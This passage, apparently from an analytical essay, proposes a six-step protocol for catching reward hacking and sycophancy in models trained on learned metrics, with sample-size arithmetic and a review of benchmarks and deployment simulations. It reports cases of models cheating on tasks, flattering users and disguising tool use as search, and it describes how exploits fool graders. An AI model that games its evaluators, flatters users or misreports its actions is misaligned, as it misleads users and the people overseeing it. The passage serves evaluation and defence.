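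The sycophancy category is closer to the GPT-4o failure. A model estimates the probability of an uncertain event, first with no information about the user and then with information about what the user believes or has invested in. The score is the shift towards the user's side as a share of the largest shift possible. If the estimate rises from 60% to 64% for a user who expects the event, the score is 4/40, or 10%. The nine models scored between 9% and 35%. This measure has the advantage that nobody has to judge tone, but it would miss a model that praised a user's bad business plan without changing its forecasts.

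Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. Its definition of reward hacking, exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria without completing the intended task, is broad enough to include prose written to exploit a grader. But the announcement doesn't mention any test of open-ended writing, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the results as showing how models behave as autonomous agents. The reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, and iAfrica lists rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. A single hack in 25 runs would be 4%, so 0.8% implies an average of at least five runs per scenario. Repeating the scenarios makes the rate more precise without testing new ways to cheat.

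The two benchmarks also give different cheating rates for the same model. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate on CheatBench was 47%, while Gray Swan lists it among the models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. Some of the difference may come from the version tested, since iAfrica refers to GPT-6.2 Astra, but more of it probably comes from the scenarios. Phan and colleagues found that changing one sentence in the prompt for a chess task sharply reduced cheating, and they warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. If rates vary this much between two sets of agent tasks, a developer can't use either to estimate how often a summariser games its reward model.

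### How many texts to read

A developer therefore has to examine the policy's own texts, and the number needed depends on how rare the failure is. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of texts, the chance that n independent texts all lack it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A single strange text is easy to dismiss as an ordinary mistake, so the table also shows the number of texts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, about 6.3/p.

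| Share of texts with the failure | Texts needed to see one case | Texts needed to see three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 630 |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,300 |

A rate of 0.25% is realistic for serious misbehaviour by agents. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI found before release that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks. Someone who read the records of 300 such tasks would have had only a 53% chance of seeing a case.

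If readers find no failures in 3,000 texts, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. If each had received one response a week, a 0.1% failure rate would have meant 500,000 bad responses every week.

These numbers assume that readers recognise every failure. If they recognise half, they need twice as many texts. The numbers also depend on where the failures occur. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of responses on one topic, and that topic accounts for a twentieth of all prompts. Readers would need a random sample of 6,000 texts, but only 300 if they knew which topic to check. An audit of the metric can identify the topic, as with Skywork's topic-dependent preference for triple spaces.

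In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had already noticed that something was wrong, but the company lacked a way to measure it and a rule for what to do next, so reading more outputs wouldn't have solved the problem.

### A protocol in six steps

The methods work best when ordered so that each makes the next more informative. There is some evidence for most of them individually, but the thresholds and the way of combining them are proposals.

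| Step | What it should produce | Evidence so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the metric | A list of features it overrates | Policies learned planted preferences for bold text and lists | Treating a passed audit as a sign of safety |
| Stress it by optimisation | Exploits that nobody thought to test | Training on BLEURT exposed the hotel review | How long to train, and from which models |
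| Plant a bias | The recall of the detectors and readers | Small tests with familiar biases | Applying that recall to natural exploits |
| Grade with held-out references | An estimate of true quality | Human raters found errors that six metrics missed | Choosing references by how few errors they share |
| Read samples | Problems that the scores miss | GPT-4o's expert testers sensed one | Setting the number of texts by formula |
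| Apply a stopping rule | A decision about release | Stopping at an earlier checkpoint can preserve quality | Fixing the thresholds in advance |

For example, a developer training a model to summarise council news might learn from the audit that the reward model overrates length and quotations from officials. A throwaway copy of the policy, trained much harder than the real one will be, might learn to end every summary with "Residents are advised to plan ahead." The developer would then have three features to count in the real policy's summaries, and could repair the reward model before paying for the main run.

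Next, the developer measures how good the planned checks are. They train ten small policies, each with a bonus for a different useless feature, and pass them to the detectors and readers who will later check the real policy. They should also mix in some clean policies, without telling anyone doing the checking which are which. Suppose the checks identify six of the ten planted features and raise no false alarms. Their recall is 60%, although with only ten policies the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

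A developer who knows the checks' recall can estimate the risk that remains after a pass. If the developer initially put the chance of an exploit in the real policy at 30%, a pass from checks with 60% recall lowers it to about 15% (0.12/0.82). That reduction is useful, but a developer who didn't know the recall might have treated the pass as proof that there was no exploit. Natural exploits may well be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case the remaining risk is higher.

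A reference is held out only if nobody has used it to choose anything. Developers often compare many checkpoints on the same reference and release the best, which is a mild form of best-of-n selection. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each average score has a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. Grading the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this overestimate but not any shared bias, so the final grade should come from a different judge, preferably people with enough time to check the summaries against the articles.

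The readers should see summaries from the original and trained models side by side, in batches, without knowing which model wrote each one. They should also be free to report things that no checklist mentions. OpenAI calls its version of this "vibe checks", and in the GPT-4o case it was the only check that gave any warning.

The developer should write the stopping rule before seeing any results, because a good score is hard to give up afterwards. One rule could end training if the reference score falls at two checkpoints in a row while the proxy score keeps rising. Another could block release if raters prefer the old model, or if a useless feature has become more common in the outputs and removing it lowers the proxy score.

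A rule that blocked release after any alarm would be too strict. With five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 23% of good policies would fail at least one. Repeating a failed check on new texts, and blocking release only if it failed again, would cut this to about 1%. But a detector that wrongly flags useful headings as gaming will flag them again on the new texts, so someone still has to read the flagged texts.

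### Has anyone shown that such tests predict failures?

No published trial appears to have tested whether a protocol like this predicts reward hacking after release. The nearest work is OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to real conversations users had with an earlier model. An automated judge counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and the developer uses the count to forecast the rate after release.

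OpenAI tested the forecasts on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations (The Decoder, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*). For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see how the released model behaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

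It is less certain that the simulation beats a simpler baseline, which forecasts that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did. In the cases with large changes, the simulation came closer to the true rate than this baseline in 8 of 11 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about 11% of the time. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a secondary source, describes the results across all categories as more mixed, with forecasts typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of up to about 10. It also says that automated checks would have caught a new problem before release, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

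This is evidence that developers can forecast some behaviour before release, but it doesn't settle whether they can forecast reward hacking in text. The same measurement produces both the forecast and the rate after release, so if the judge can't detect an invented quotation, it will miss it both times and the forecast will look accurate. Replaying old conversations also reveals little about how users and a model influence each other over weeks, which OpenAI said it had failed to take into account with GPT-4o.

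Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations. OpenAI has examined whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection, by having five models generate new responses to about 100,000 of its conversations. OpenAI warns that the way people use AI has changed, so older conversations may not bring out today's failures.

OpenAI could run a small retrospective test. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o and withdrawn one of them for sycophancy. An outside team could apply the protocol to all five, without knowing which was which, and see whether the results identified the withdrawn one. Because evaluators now know to look for sycophancy, the team would have to fix its checks in advance and leave out any that researchers designed in response to this case. Even a perfect result would rest on a single failure, and a random guess would be right one time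 in five.

A proper trial of the protocol would need many policies, so researchers could train about 40 summarisers and chat models against ordinary learned metrics, varying the amount of optimisation so that perhaps half end up worse than the models they started from. One team would apply the protocol and publish a verdict on each policy, along with the exploits it expects and how often it expects them to appear.

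All 40 policies, including those that had failed the protocol, would then go to volunteers who had agreed to use experimental systems for low-risk tasks. If only the approved policies were released, nobody could find out whether the rejections were false alarms. After several weeks, experts who didn't know the verdicts would judge 300 texts from each policy against those of its original model. They would have time to check sources and wouldn't use any of the protocol's judges or metrics. Reading the 12,000 texts would be the main expense, and it would still miss many failures that occur in fewer than 1% of a policy's texts.

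With 20 failed policies, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a useful protocol from a nearly useless one. The researchers should also record the results of two cheaper methods on the same policies: an A/B test like the one OpenAI used in approving the GPT-4o update, and one careful person reading 300 texts before release. If the reader alone predicted the failures as well as the full six-step protocol, developers could drop most of the protocol and pay for more reading.
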